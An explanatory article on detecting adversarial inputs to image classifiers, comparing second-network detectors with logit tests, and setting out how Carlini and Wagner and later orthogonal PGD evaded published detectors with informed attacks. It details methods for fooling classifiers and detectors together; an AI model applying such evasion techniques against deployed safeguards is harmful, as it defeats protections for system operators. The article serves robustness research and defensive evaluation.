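# Detecting adversarial inputs with a second network or with a test on the classifier's logits: cost, accuracy and resistance to informed attackers

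## Adversarial inputs, logits and how a detector is judged

A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or emails into spam and not spam. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, dates demonstrations on spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since made adversarial examples for speech recognisers, malware scanners and video classifiers, though most work on detecting them concerns images.

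A defender can make the classifier label adversarial inputs correctly, or leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. Many papers on detection appeared around 2017, largely because the first approach was going badly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) noted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly.

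The detector can be a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial inputs, or a simple test on the logits the classifier has already computed. A simple test can require almost no extra computation, while a network may detect patterns that nobody thought to test for. The choice depends on how many adversarial inputs each detector catches, how many legitimate inputs it wrongly rejects, and above all how well it still performs once attackers know it is there.

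### One image, and how to measure the change

The standard example of an adversarial input is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise to the photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3%. These figures come from the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. A person sees no difference between the two images. The noise changed no value in the picture by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a standard 8-bit PNG file could not store so small a change.

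Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes to an input can have a large effect. A unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change per pixel stays fixed. A colour image 299 pixels square has 268,203 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of only 0.01, the total shifts by almost 19. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

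Two measures of how much an input has been altered are in common use. The L∞ distance between an original x and an altered x′ is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. A common L∞ budget is 8/255 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to about 3% of the range. One change can be larger than another in L∞ but smaller in L2. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1 in both measures, which is 32 times the 8/255 L∞ budget. Moving all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 stays within that budget but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

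Neither measure models human eyesight or real attackers well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets are "highly limited" as descriptions of a threat. But they defend the budgets as well defined, and argue that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Most experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Good results on MNIST alone are weak evidence that a detector works. Carlini and Wagner traced one detector's good MNIST results to the blank margin around each digit, where pixels are almost exactly zero in real images but typically not in adversarial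 ones. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class, the logit. Writing zᵢ for the logit of class i, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier outputs the label with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. The log-odds between two classes, log(pᵢ / pⱼ), equals the difference between their logits, zᵢ − zⱼ. With logits of 5 and 1, the log-odds is 4, so the classifier assigns the first class about 55 times the probability of the second.

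The overall level of the logits can't be recovered from the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the log-odds, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels.

The exponential also makes high confidence easy to reach. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when fed pure random noise.

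### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced the panda picture. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the true label y gets a low probability. FGSM takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by ε in that direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round computes

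xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. The attacker can start from a random point within the budget and restart many times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

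The C&W attack turns the problem round. PGD does as much damage as it can within a fixed budget, whereas the method of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 version it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

with the logits taken at x′. The first term is the squared L2 distance. The second falls as the target class overtakes its nearest rival, and stops falling once its lead reaches κ. A binary search sets the weight c. The choice of logits over probabilities matters a good deal here. The gradient of a probability is tiny near the original image and then grows exponentially, so no single value of c suits the whole search; in one configuration, on the hardest target labels, two of the probability-based versions succeeded less than a fifth of the time,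 while the logit version always did.

The setting κ controls confidence. At κ = 0 the target class barely wins. A larger κ requires it to lead by κ units of log-odds. With ten classes, a lead of 4 gives the wrong label a probability of at least 0.86. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, set κ to 50, a lead at which the probability is practically 1. They also combined the two methods by running 50 steps of PGD with the C&W loss inside an L∞ budget of 8/255. They labelled the result "CW", so an attack with that name does not always search for the smallest change.

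### A second network or a test on the logits

Developers usually build a second-network detector by running an attack on the classifier and training a network to tell the altered images from the originals. The network may take as input the image itself or the activity of the classifier's inner layers. What it learns about adversarial inputs depends on the attack used to train it.

A logit test computes a statistic from the classifier's logits and flags the input when it crosses a threshold. The simplest versions need no training beyond the classifier's own. Some detectors combine the use of logits with a second network. For example, Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network whose only inputs were logits. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, covers other families, including detectors that alter the input and check whether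 the prediction stays the same.

The most basic logit test uses the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It flags an input if the largest pᵢ is too low. Correctly classified inputs tend to score higher than errors and unfamiliar inputs, even though confidence is a poor guide to the chance of being right, as the noise experiment showed.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy instead:

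E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Ordinary training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data, so the test flags inputs whose energy is too high. The logarithm of the maximum probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels the overall height of the logits, so the maximum probability does not depend on that height. Three invented sets of logits show the effect.

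| Logits | Maximum probability | Log-odds of the top two classes | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 4 | −5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 4 | −10.02 |
| (5, 4.9, 0) | 0.523 | 0.1 | −5.65 |

A test on the maximum probability cannot distinguish the first two rows, but their energies differ by five units. Liu and colleagues give a real example, in which a CIFAR-10 image received a maximum probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19. A photograph of a house number, a type of picture the classifier had not been trained on, received 0.99 and −7.11.

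The third row resembles a C&W example made with κ near zero. Its maximum probability is low enough to be suspicious, but it has lower energy than the first row, so an energy test would rate it as the more normal of the two.

Both tests come from work on classifier mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, where nobody is trying to evade detection. An attacker can raise the maximum probability directly by raising κ, and can add the energy to the loss because it is a smooth function of the logits. Results on unfamiliar images therefore can't replace measurements on adversarial ones.

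### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Each of these detectors gives every input a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A defender can fix the FPR at 1% using only ordinary inputs, by setting the threshold at the score that the highest-scoring 1% of them exceed.

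The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, called the AUC or AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC can still hide a detector that is useless at the threshold a defender needs. Suppose that 2% of ordinary inputs score above every adversarial input and the other 98% score below all of them. The AUC is 0.98, yet at an FPR of 1% the detector catches nothing. Milder versions turn up in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, maximum probability and energy had almost the same average AUC for unfamiliar images, 0.909 and 0.919. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, they caught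 49% and 67%. (Work on unfamiliar inputs often counts the ordinary input as the "positive", so the published figures there are false positive rates of 51% and 33%, meaning unfamiliar images that got through.)

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a worse summary still. On a test set that is half adversarial, it equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. A detector that flags 80% of adversarial inputs and no ordinary ones scores 90%. So does one that flags every adversarial input and a fifth of the ordinary ones, though few services could accept turning away one honest user in five. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report both rates, or at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Even that FPR may be too high, because most alarms will be false when attacks are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that when almost all test inputs are ordinary, a detector that never flags anything gets a high accuracy.

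### What the attacker knows

These rates depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the parameters. This white-box access to the whole system lets the attacker compute gradients through the classifier and detector together.

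Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish what an attacker knows about the classifier from what the attacker knows about the detector. The distinction matters when reading other papers, because an attacker who is unaware of the detector often has complete access to the classifier. A detector reported to stop "white-box attacks" may therefore have been tested only against attackers who didn't know it existed.

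In an adaptive attack, the fully informed attacker writes a new loss that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector does not flag the input, then runs a strong iterative attack on that loss. An attacker with limited knowledge trains a substitute detector on other data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the resulting inputs to fool the real one too, as they often do. Carlini and Wagner simulate this by splitting the training data between attacker and defender. They consider the limited-knowledge test worth running only when an attack designed without knowledge of the detector fails and the fully informed attack succeeds.

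Security practice assumes a fully informed attacker. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, and Claude Shannon put it as "The enemy knows the system." Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep an algorithm secret, and that resistance to an attacker with full access implies resistance to weaker ones, but not the reverse. They call success against unaware attackers an "absolute bare-minimum", and report that Carlini and Wagner now discourage citing the 2017 paper to justify testing only against such attackers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box testing, in which the attacker has full access to the model, is popular because it permits strong attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate of a defence's robustness. Hiding a classifier's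 parameters gives limited protection, since according to NIST, recent attacks that only send it queries and read its answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Many real attackers are much less sophisticated. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. A detector that fails against informed attackers could still stop some of this traffic, but its score is weak evidence of how it will perform once someone studies it.

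Under this rule, Carlini and colleagues still allow a secret that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input qualifies, provided the attacker may know its distribution. A fixed secret vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

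## The first second-network detectors and how they were evaded

Three research groups published second-network detectors between February and April 2017. One attached its detector to the classifier, one trained a separate network, and one gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. By November, Carlini and Wagner had evaded all three. The detectors are now obsolete, but researchers still test new detectors with attacks developed from Carlini and Wagner's work.

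### A detector attached to the classifier

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) found that a second network can often detect altered images that a person can't tell from the originals. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network, or ResNet, a design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input. It labelled 91.3% of ordinary test images correctly.

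The detector was a small convolutional network that branched off one of the classifier's inner layers and output the probability that an input was adversarial. Its training set contained the classifier's own training images and one adversarial copy of each, made by attacking the trained classifier. The classifier's weights stayed frozen while the detector trained, so the classifier labelled ordinary images exactly as before.

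The branch worked best at a middle layer for most attacks, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the image's full resolution. A later layer worked better for DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the image, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The other attacks were FGSM and an iterative version of it, which takes ten small steps much as PGD does. The L∞ budgets were only 1 to 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of a colour channel.

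Metzen and colleagues were surprised by how well their detector worked against an attacker unaware of it. Its accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Half the test set was ordinary and half was adversarial, so the false positive rate can't be determined from these figures.

A repeat of the experiment used larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes and a different classifier. The detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except the weakest setting of the iterative L2 attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at three times the strength recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy. The weak changes were therefore detectable, but a network trained only on them failed to find the pattern.

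More generally, detectors trained on small changes to the input usually caught larger ones, but detectors trained on large changes often missed small ones. A defender would therefore want to train on the weakest attacks that still fool the classifier, but those are the hardest to learn from.

Transfer between different attacks was just as uneven. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterative attack also caught FGSM, which is weaker, but a detector trained on FGSM did poorly on the iterative attack. Detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly on CIFAR-10 but well on ImageNet, where the one trained on DeepFool's L∞ version scored 81% to 91% on all five attacks. Also on ImageNet, a detector trained on the iterative L2 attack scored 90% on that attack but only 61% on its L∞ counterpart, where guessing gives 50%. So a defender could not know in advance which attack would make the best training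 data.

Metzen and colleagues explained both the successes and the failures by regularities in the attacks. Many different changes to an input can fool the classifier, but each attack they tested seems to produce changes with a consistent pattern, which the detector learns. If so, a detector transfers to a new attack only if that attack produces similar patterns, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid the pattern it learned.

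### Their own attack on both networks

The paper included such an attacker, with white-box access to both networks. Metzen and colleagues thought this was a stronger assumption than access to the classifier alone, because a system often has to show users its labels but can keep the detector's output to itself. (A system that refuses flagged inputs still reveals the detector's decision each time, though it can hide the score.)

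Their joint attack replaces the single gradient of the iterative attack with a weighted pair:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true label, and J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Raising J_cls makes the classifier wrong, and raising J_det makes the detector assign a high probability to the image being ordinary. Clip keeps every value within the budget. The attacker targets only the classifier at σ = 0 and only the detector at σ = 1.

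Because the formula uses only the signs of the gradients, each step can change a pixel value by only a few amounts. Where the two signs agree, the value moves by the full step α. Where they conflict, it moves by (1 − 2σ)α in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, which is 0.4α at σ = 0.3, 0.2α at σ = 0.4 and zero at σ = 0.5. The attack therefore makes its largest changes to the values that help against both networks. This may be why Metzen and colleagues found a small α essential, since with large steps the values where the signs conflict would also soon reach the edge of the budget, and the weighting would stop mattering.

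The attack had a budget of one level out of 255. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. The detector's accuracy was measured only on images that the classifier got wrong, since an attack with σ near 1 can evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged.

The remedy was to train the detector against this attack. The procedure attacked about half the images in each training batch anew, using the current detector's gradients and a randomly chosen σ. The training stabilized in practice, though the detector and attack could in principle have kept adapting to each other indefinitely. The retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every value of σ.

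That was a real improvement, but 70% on a balanced test set is a modest score, because a detector can reach it while missing three in ten adversarial images and rejecting three in ten ordinary ones. Metzen and colleagues tested the retrained detector against the kind of attack it had trained on, so the result doesn't show how it would do against a better one. The idea of training a second network on attacks aimed at it outlasted this detector, and later researchers still used it, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did in *Learning to Verify*.

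### A separate network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, made the detector independent of the classifier. It was an ordinary image network that took the raw image as input and classified it as clean or adversarial. A defender could put it in front of any classifier without changing or inspecting that classifier.

The network correctly identified 99% to 100% of clean images and nearly all adversarial ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The attacks were FGSM and a close variant that steers the classifier towards a chosen wrong label.

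Gong and colleagues found that their detector could fail when perturbations were smaller than those it was trained on. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images with ε = 0.03, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and tested it at several values of ε. It flagged 99.97% of adversarial images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. Across their experiments, the detector caught either nearly all of a set of adversarial images or nearly none.

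It similarly failed to generalise from one attack to another. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one pixel at a time, choosing each time the one that most pushes the image towards the target label, so it leaves most of the image untouched. A detector trained on FGSM images missed JSMA images, and one trained on JSMA images missed FGSM images. Training on both attacks gave over 99% on each. Gong and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversarial image to two unrelated photograph collections, where training a network on one teaches it nothing about the other. If that comparison holds, a defender needs examples of every attack in advance.

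They still described the detector as robust because it withstood a second-round attack. They took images that already fooled the classifier and attacked them again using the detector's gradients, and the detector flagged all of them. It also flagged nearly all clean images given the same attack, which casts doubt on the first result. The gradient-sign method leaves the traces that the detector had learned to recognise, so using it to evade the detector probably just added more of them. The experiment showed that one crude attack failed, which is much weaker evidence of robustness than showing that every attack would fail.

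### An extra class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, first used a statistical test to compare a batch of inputs with the training data. The test often needed about 50 adversarial inputs and could not identify which inputs in a batch were adversarial. To detect individual adversarial inputs, they added an extra class to the classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class.

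They first trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it to obtain adversarial examples. They then trained a new classifier, with an additional class for adversarial examples, on batches that were two-thirds ordinary and one-third adversarial. This method replaces the classifier rather than adding a second network beside it. It lowered accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The new classifier put 0.5% of ordinary digits in the adversarial class.

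Grosse and colleagues computed their test attacks directly on the new classifier, which is a stricter test than attacking the old one. It still flagged 99.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.275 and 83.8% of JSMA examples. When trained on JSMA examples, the classifier also caught about 97% of FGSM examples at the same ε, but when trained on FGSM examples, it caught fewer than 10% of JSMA examples. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, had found no transfer in either direction.

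On a collection of Android apps, some of them malware, the extra class caught no adversarial examples. But the attacker had to change more features of an app to fool the classifier, an average of 5.8, up from 2.3. Grosse and colleagues counted this as a partial success because it increased the attacker's work by about 150%.

They also argued that detection must be possible. If adversarial examples followed the same distribution as the training data, they reasoned, the classifier would label them correctly. Since it doesn't, the two distributions differ, and a good enough test with enough samples will find the difference. This is a reason to expect some difference for any one attack, but the next attack may not produce the same one, and an attacker who knows what the detector tests for will produce a different distribution.

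### The re-test against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner re-implemented all three detectors and reproduced the good results on FGSM and JSMA. The detector on the classifier's inner layers detected 99% of the adversarial inputs, and the other two detected nearly 100%. They then tried the C&W attack, at first without using any knowledge of the detectors.

The separate network and the extra class both worked well on MNIST. After training on C&W examples, the extra class caught 98.5% of new ones, and the separate network distinguished clean from adversarial digits with 98% accuracy. Both did much worse on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner remark that neither paper had claimed to work on CIFAR-10, though Gong and colleagues had reported near-perfect scores there against the gradient-sign attacks.

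Metzen and colleagues' detector did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, with a TPR of 81% at an FPR of 28%. That is 76.5% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 65% for the other two detectors. No service could use it, because it would reject more than a quarter of legitimate inputs and miss about a fifth of attacks, even when the attackers didn't know about it.

It is less clear how much the 81% figure reflects the detector's design and how much it reflects the difficulty of training it. Carlini and Wagner found training "very difficult and highly sensitive" and reported the best detector they managed to train after trying different optimisers, settings and starting points. In their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that Metzen and colleagues had described training as easy. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because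 that remark concerned the version that learns from the joint attack, and the same paper described a detector that failed to learn at all from weak attacks on ImageNet. Better training might have improved on 81%, but it would not have protected the original detector from informed attackers, because the joint attack of Metzen and colleagues had already brought their own copy close to chance.

### Turning two networks into one

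For the informed attack, Carlini and Wagner wanted to use the C&W attack unchanged. That attack works on the logits of a single classifier, but here the attacker had to fool two networks. They therefore combined the two networks into a function G that behaves like one classifier with N + 1 classes, where the last class means "adversarial".

Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input and negative when it doesn't. Then

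G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, with n = N

The first N outputs are simply the classifier's own logits. The last output is the classifier's largest logit multiplied by Z_D + 1. If the detector flags the input, this multiplier is greater than 1, so the last output exceeds every ordinary logit and G answers "adversarial". If the detector passes the input, the multiplier is less than 1, so the last output stays below the largest logit and G gives the same label as the classifier. (This requires the largest logit to be positive. An attacker can ensure that by adding a constant to all the classifier's logits, which leaves its labels unchanged.)

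If G assigns an image to an ordinary class t, the classifier therefore labels it t and the detector does not flag it. The attacker now only has to make G output t, which is what the C&W attack was built to do. The attack's loss measures how far the target class scores below the highest-scoring other class. An invented example with three ordinary classes shows how this loss behaves at κ = 0. The first class is the true one and the second is the target.

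| Stage of the attack | Classifier's logits | Detector's logit | Fourth output of G | Label given by G | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (8, 3, 1) | −2 | −8 | class 1 | 5 |
| Classifier fooled, detector not | (5, 9, 1) | 0.5 | 13.5 | adversarial | 4.5 |
| Both fooled | (5, 8, 1) | −0.25 | 6 | class 2 | 0 |

At the start, the true class has the largest non-target output, so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the second. In the middle row, the classifier already gives the wrong label, but the detector flags the input, and the fourth output is now the largest non-target output. The loss equals the detector's logit times the target's logit, 0.5 × 9, and the attack reduces it mainly by lowering the detector's logit. The loss reaches zero only when both networks are fooled. The attacker no longer needs a weight like σ to balance the two goals, because the maximum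 in the loss always selects the largest non-target output.

### Why the scale of G matters

Any expression for the last output would give G the right labels if it exceeded the other outputs exactly when the detector fires. The choice of expression matters because no single weight c suits the whole search if the loss's gradient varies by several orders of magnitude, which is also why the C&W attack uses logits.

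Using the detector's logit, Z_D, instead of its probability avoids the flattening that occurs when the detector is confident. The probability is the sigmoid of the logit, 1 / (1 + exp(−Z_D)). When the logit is 10, the detector is almost certain and the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.000045. When the logit is 0, the slope is 0.25, about 5,500 times as steep. An attack that used the probability would barely respond to the detector at a logit of 10 and would respond to little else at a logit of 0. Multiplying by the classifier's largest logit puts the detector's output on the same scale as the classifier's logits. Carlini and Wagner describe the resulting function as mostly linear.

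The joint attack of Metzen and colleagues avoided the problem of scale by keeping only the signs of the gradients, but this discarded information about how much each pixel matters.

Carlini and Wagner show that an attack loss on the wrong scale can make a detector look more robust than it is. Another detector in their study runs the classifier many times with some of its units randomly switched off (dropout) and flags inputs whose predictions vary too much. They first built G in the same way, with the measured variation in place of the detector's logit. This attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, because the variation was computed from probabilities and no single c worked. They then fixed a number of random choices of which units to switch off, averaged the usual logit loss over them, and attacked that average. The new attack fooled the detector 98%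 of the time.

### How much extra distortion the detectors forced

Using G, the informed attack defeated both the separate network and the detector on the classifier's inner layers. The extra class did not require G, because the classifier already had N + 1 outputs and the ordinary C&W attack could target it directly. Attacks on the separate network and the extra class succeeded 100% of the time. The remaining measure of a detector's value is how much it increases the smallest change needed for a successful attack. The table gives the mean L2 distance between the adversarial and original images, and includes two other detectors from the same study for comparison. These are the dropout test and a test of whether the activity of the classifier's last hidden layer resembles that of training images.

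| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Dropout test | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Resemblance to training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

Even with the 34% increase, the change to the picture is small. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.227 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each one by about 0.004, or roughly one level out of 255. Carlini and Wagner found these images indistinguishable from the originals. Only the last two detectors in the table forced changes large enough for people to begin to notice, and only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the separate network and the extra class raised the distance by less than 5%.

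Carlini and Wagner concluded that second networks were the least effective of the detectors they studied. They reasoned that if gradient descent can find an input that fools the classifier, it can usually find one that fools the detector as well.

Their paper does not report an attack on the retrained detector of Metzen and colleagues. It describes training the network on inner layers in the same way as the separate network, without using the joint attack during training. The re-test therefore defeated detectors trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, but only the designers had tested the 70% figure for the version trained against an informed attacker.

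### Attacking a detector without access to it

A defender might try to keep the detector secret. Grosse and colleagues had tested their method in this situation and found that it worked even better. They trained a substitute classifier on the same data as the defended one, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and passed these to the defended classifier. On MNIST, the defended classifier flagged or correctly labelled between 93% and 97% of the JSMA examples and almost all of the FGSM examples.

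Carlini and Wagner ran a similar test and got the opposite result. They trained a classifier with an extra class on each half of the training data, one for the attacker and one for the defender, and ran the C&W attack on the attacker's classifier. The resulting images fooled the defender's classifier 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distance of 5.3. With no detector on either classifier, the success rate was also 98% and the mean distance was 5.1, so the extra class increased the distance by 4%. They report that the separate network gave identical results.

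Their attacker had less information than the one in the earlier test, who had used the defender's own training data, but the stronger attack more than compensated. Transferred attacks needed larger changes, with a distance of over 5, compared with little more than 2 for attacks with direct access. Secrecy therefore gave some protection on MNIST, but it gave nearly as much to an undefended classifier.

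For the detector on inner layers, they assumed that the attacker knew the classifier and lacked access only to the detector. They trained two detectors on separate halves of the data, then tested whether adversarial examples made to fool the first would also fool the second. Examples that barely fooled the first detector fooled the second 84% of the time. Examples that fooled the first by a wide margin succeeded 98% of the time but needed 28% more distortion. The paper gives these figures for MNIST, although it otherwise tested this detector on CIFAR-10. If the figures hold more generally, an attacker who can train a similar detector has little need for access to the real one.

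### Working on one goal at a time

After 2017, many designers of detectors tested them with attacks that optimized a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. Some detectors withstood these attacks, often because the attacks were poorly tuned. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) introduced a version of PGD in which each step targets either the classifier or the detector and avoids undoing progress against the other.

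An attack that optimizes a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses can waste its perturbation budget. It may keep lowering the detector's score after the detector has stopped flagging the image, even though the classifier still gives the right label. Changing the weight helps only partly, because the best weight at the start of the search may be wrong at the end.

Their simpler method, selective descent, checks at each step whether the classifier outputs the target label. If it doesn't, the step lowers the classifier's loss on that label; otherwise, the step lowers the detector's score. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, and when they do, each step undoes the one before.

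The orthogonal method corrects for this. Write u for the gradient of the loss the attack is currently working on and v for the gradient of the other. The attack removes from u the part that lies along v:

u′ = u − ( (u · v) / (v · v) ) v

The result u′ is at right angles to v, so a small step along it leaves the other loss almost unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the two methods against four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. One of them, Dense Layer Analysis, was based directly on the 2017 designs and used a second network to read the activity of the classifier's inner layers. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time with a budget of 0.01. At that budget and an FPR of 5%, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal method 37%. At the common budget of 8/255, both succeeded every time. Even when the defender accepted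 an FPR of 50%, selective descent got 86% of its images past both networks.

The orthogonal method did better than the other method on some other detectors, so neither method is always better. It reached 100% success against all four detectors at the larger budget and a false positive rate of 5%. The attacks on CIFAR-10 took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Orthogonal PGD has since become a common test for new detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between a classifier's layers, uses it as the first of its white-box attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying it blindly, because a detector with a different design may require a different attack.

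## The log-odds test under random noise and how it was evaded

Unlike the second networks of 2017, a test on the classifier's own logits does not require a trained detector. The best-known such test, from *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), adds random noise to an input and measures how the log-odds between classes change. The log-odds of ordinary images change little, while those of most adversarial images shift back towards the true class. The test caught 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 with almost no false alarms, but a year later a better attack evaded it every time.

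### From noise to a score

Other defenders had already added noise to inputs to try to restore the correct label. Roth and colleagues point out that enough plain random noise to undo an attack usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images too much. They therefore use noise only to test for an attack, and keep the classifier's label for the unaltered input unless the test detects one.

Let y be the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, and let i be any other class. The log-odds of i against y is

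fᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)

This is negative, because y has the highest logit. Adding noise η shifts it by

gᵢ(x, η) = fᵢ(x + η) − fᵢ(x)

A positive shift means that the noise has narrowed y's lead over i. The test averages this shift over many random draws of noise.

The same shift can be normal for one pair of classes and strange for another. Noise might often make a cat look a little more like a dog, but seldom more like a truck. The defender therefore measures the shifts on ordinary training images and records a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pair. The score for class i is

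Sᵢ(x) = ( average shift − μ_{y,i} ) / σ_{y,i}

The test flags the input if the score for any class i reaches τ_{y,i}, the threshold for the pair (y, i). Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own mean, standard deviation and threshold.

Only the test's means and standard deviations are independent of the attack, although Roth and colleagues describe the whole test that way. They chose the thresholds using both ordinary and adversarial images, looking for the highest TPR with an FPR below 1%. The attack therefore had some influence on the test, though much less than it has on a trained detector.

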